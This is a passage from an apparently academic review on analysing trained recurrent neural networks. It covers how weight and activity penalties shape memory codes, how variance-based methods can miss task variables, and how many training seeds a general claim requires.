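Qian and Pehlevan then minimised a penalty on activity plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on the weights. A large $\lambda$, which favours small weights, produced a single persistent direction, much like the unit that holds $z$. Ordinary training from small initial weights produces a similar solution. A small $\lambda$ produced many recurrent directions that briefly amplified the stimulus. The effective dimensionality of the activity, measured by the participation ratio, stayed low even as the rank of the recurrent weights grew, because the last directions contained most of the variance. When they also penalised sensitivity to noise, the dimensionality rose with the rank.

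Nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern. When training mainly penalized large weights, tanh networks stored a two-valued memory at stable fixed points. When the relative penalty on weights fell below a critical value, these fixed points disappeared and the memory depended on changing activity. Each setting was tested with five random seeds.

A third set of networks had non-negative units and modelled a task in which mice remember a left or right cue until prompted to respond. Qian and Pehlevan trained 20 networks per setting to reproduce one signal from mouse premotor cortex. In each network, they used the average difference between left and right trials to find the directions for the cue, the choice and the response. They then found the principal components of the remaining activity and pushed the network's state along them during the delay. The less activity the networks used, the more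 often these pushes switched the response. A decoder built from the average differences would have ignored the components along which the state was pushed.

The networks had to remember only one variable, so this evidence does not show how efficient networks would store a conjunction. But it suggests that in controllers trained with activity penalties, the axes that best describe a task variable may differ from the directions in which a small disturbance changes the action.

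### Simple features and variance

A variable can also be easy to miss because it is harder to compute and so accounts for less variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* trained networks to report both an easy feature of the input and a more complex one. The easy feature accounted for more of the variance in the hidden layer. Learning the easy feature first could explain only part of this gap. When some networks were trained to master the hard feature before the easy one was introduced, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance.

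A conjunction such as exclusive-or is harder for a network to compute than either of its parts, so this bias would make it look unimportant. Suppose a controller has the code $(3a, 3b, 0.5ab)$ and its output depends only on the third unit. The interaction $ab$ then accounts for 1.4% of the variance, although it determines every action. Methods that rank directions by variance would put it last, and a measure of overall similarity between two controllers would mostly reflect how they encode $a$ and $b$. Rescaling each part to equal variance before comparing the controllers avoids this, as long as noise does not dominate the weakest part.

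### How many networks a claim needs

To answer a question about one controller, the experimenter needs to study only that network, using new trials and repeated decoder fits. To make claims about what a task or training method produces, the experimenter needs many networks, each counted as one observation. A thousand units from one network share the same training run, so they cannot replace further runs.

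If all $n$ networks trained with different random seeds have a property, then with 95% confidence the fraction of such networks that lack it is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This limit is 45% for five networks, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. Five networks can therefore support the claim that a solution is common, but not that it is universal. If 7% of networks use a mechanism, as in the smallest group that Ghazizadeh and Ching found, a random sample of five networks has a 70% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 20 has a 24% chance. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 42 networks.

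Comparing averages requires fewer networks if the effect is large. An experiment needs about 17 trained networks and 17 baseline networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between networks, at the 5% significance level. For a difference half as large, it needs about 64 of each.

Training more seeds does not make up for testing only one setting. Suppose an experimenter compares two activation functions, three initial weight sizes, training with and without an activity penalty, and training with and without noise. Testing every combination takes 24 settings, or 480 networks with 20 seeds each. Changing one choice at a time takes only six settings and 120 networks but misses cases where, for example, an activity penalty matters only for non-negative units. With networks of a few hundred units, either design is realistic.

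Repeating the training also helps separate stable findings from accidental ones. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms and found several internal structures for the same task and training objective. But in most training runs, the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm was relatively independent of the others.

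Even hundreds of random seeds sample only the solutions that ordinary training tends to find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they encoded task variables more nonlinearly and kept information in changing activity rather than at fixed points. Some performed better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions outside the training range. If every ordinarily trained network uses an additive code, the experimenter can conclude that the training method favours it, but claiming that the task requires it takes a proof, or at least a search of this kind that finds no alternative.
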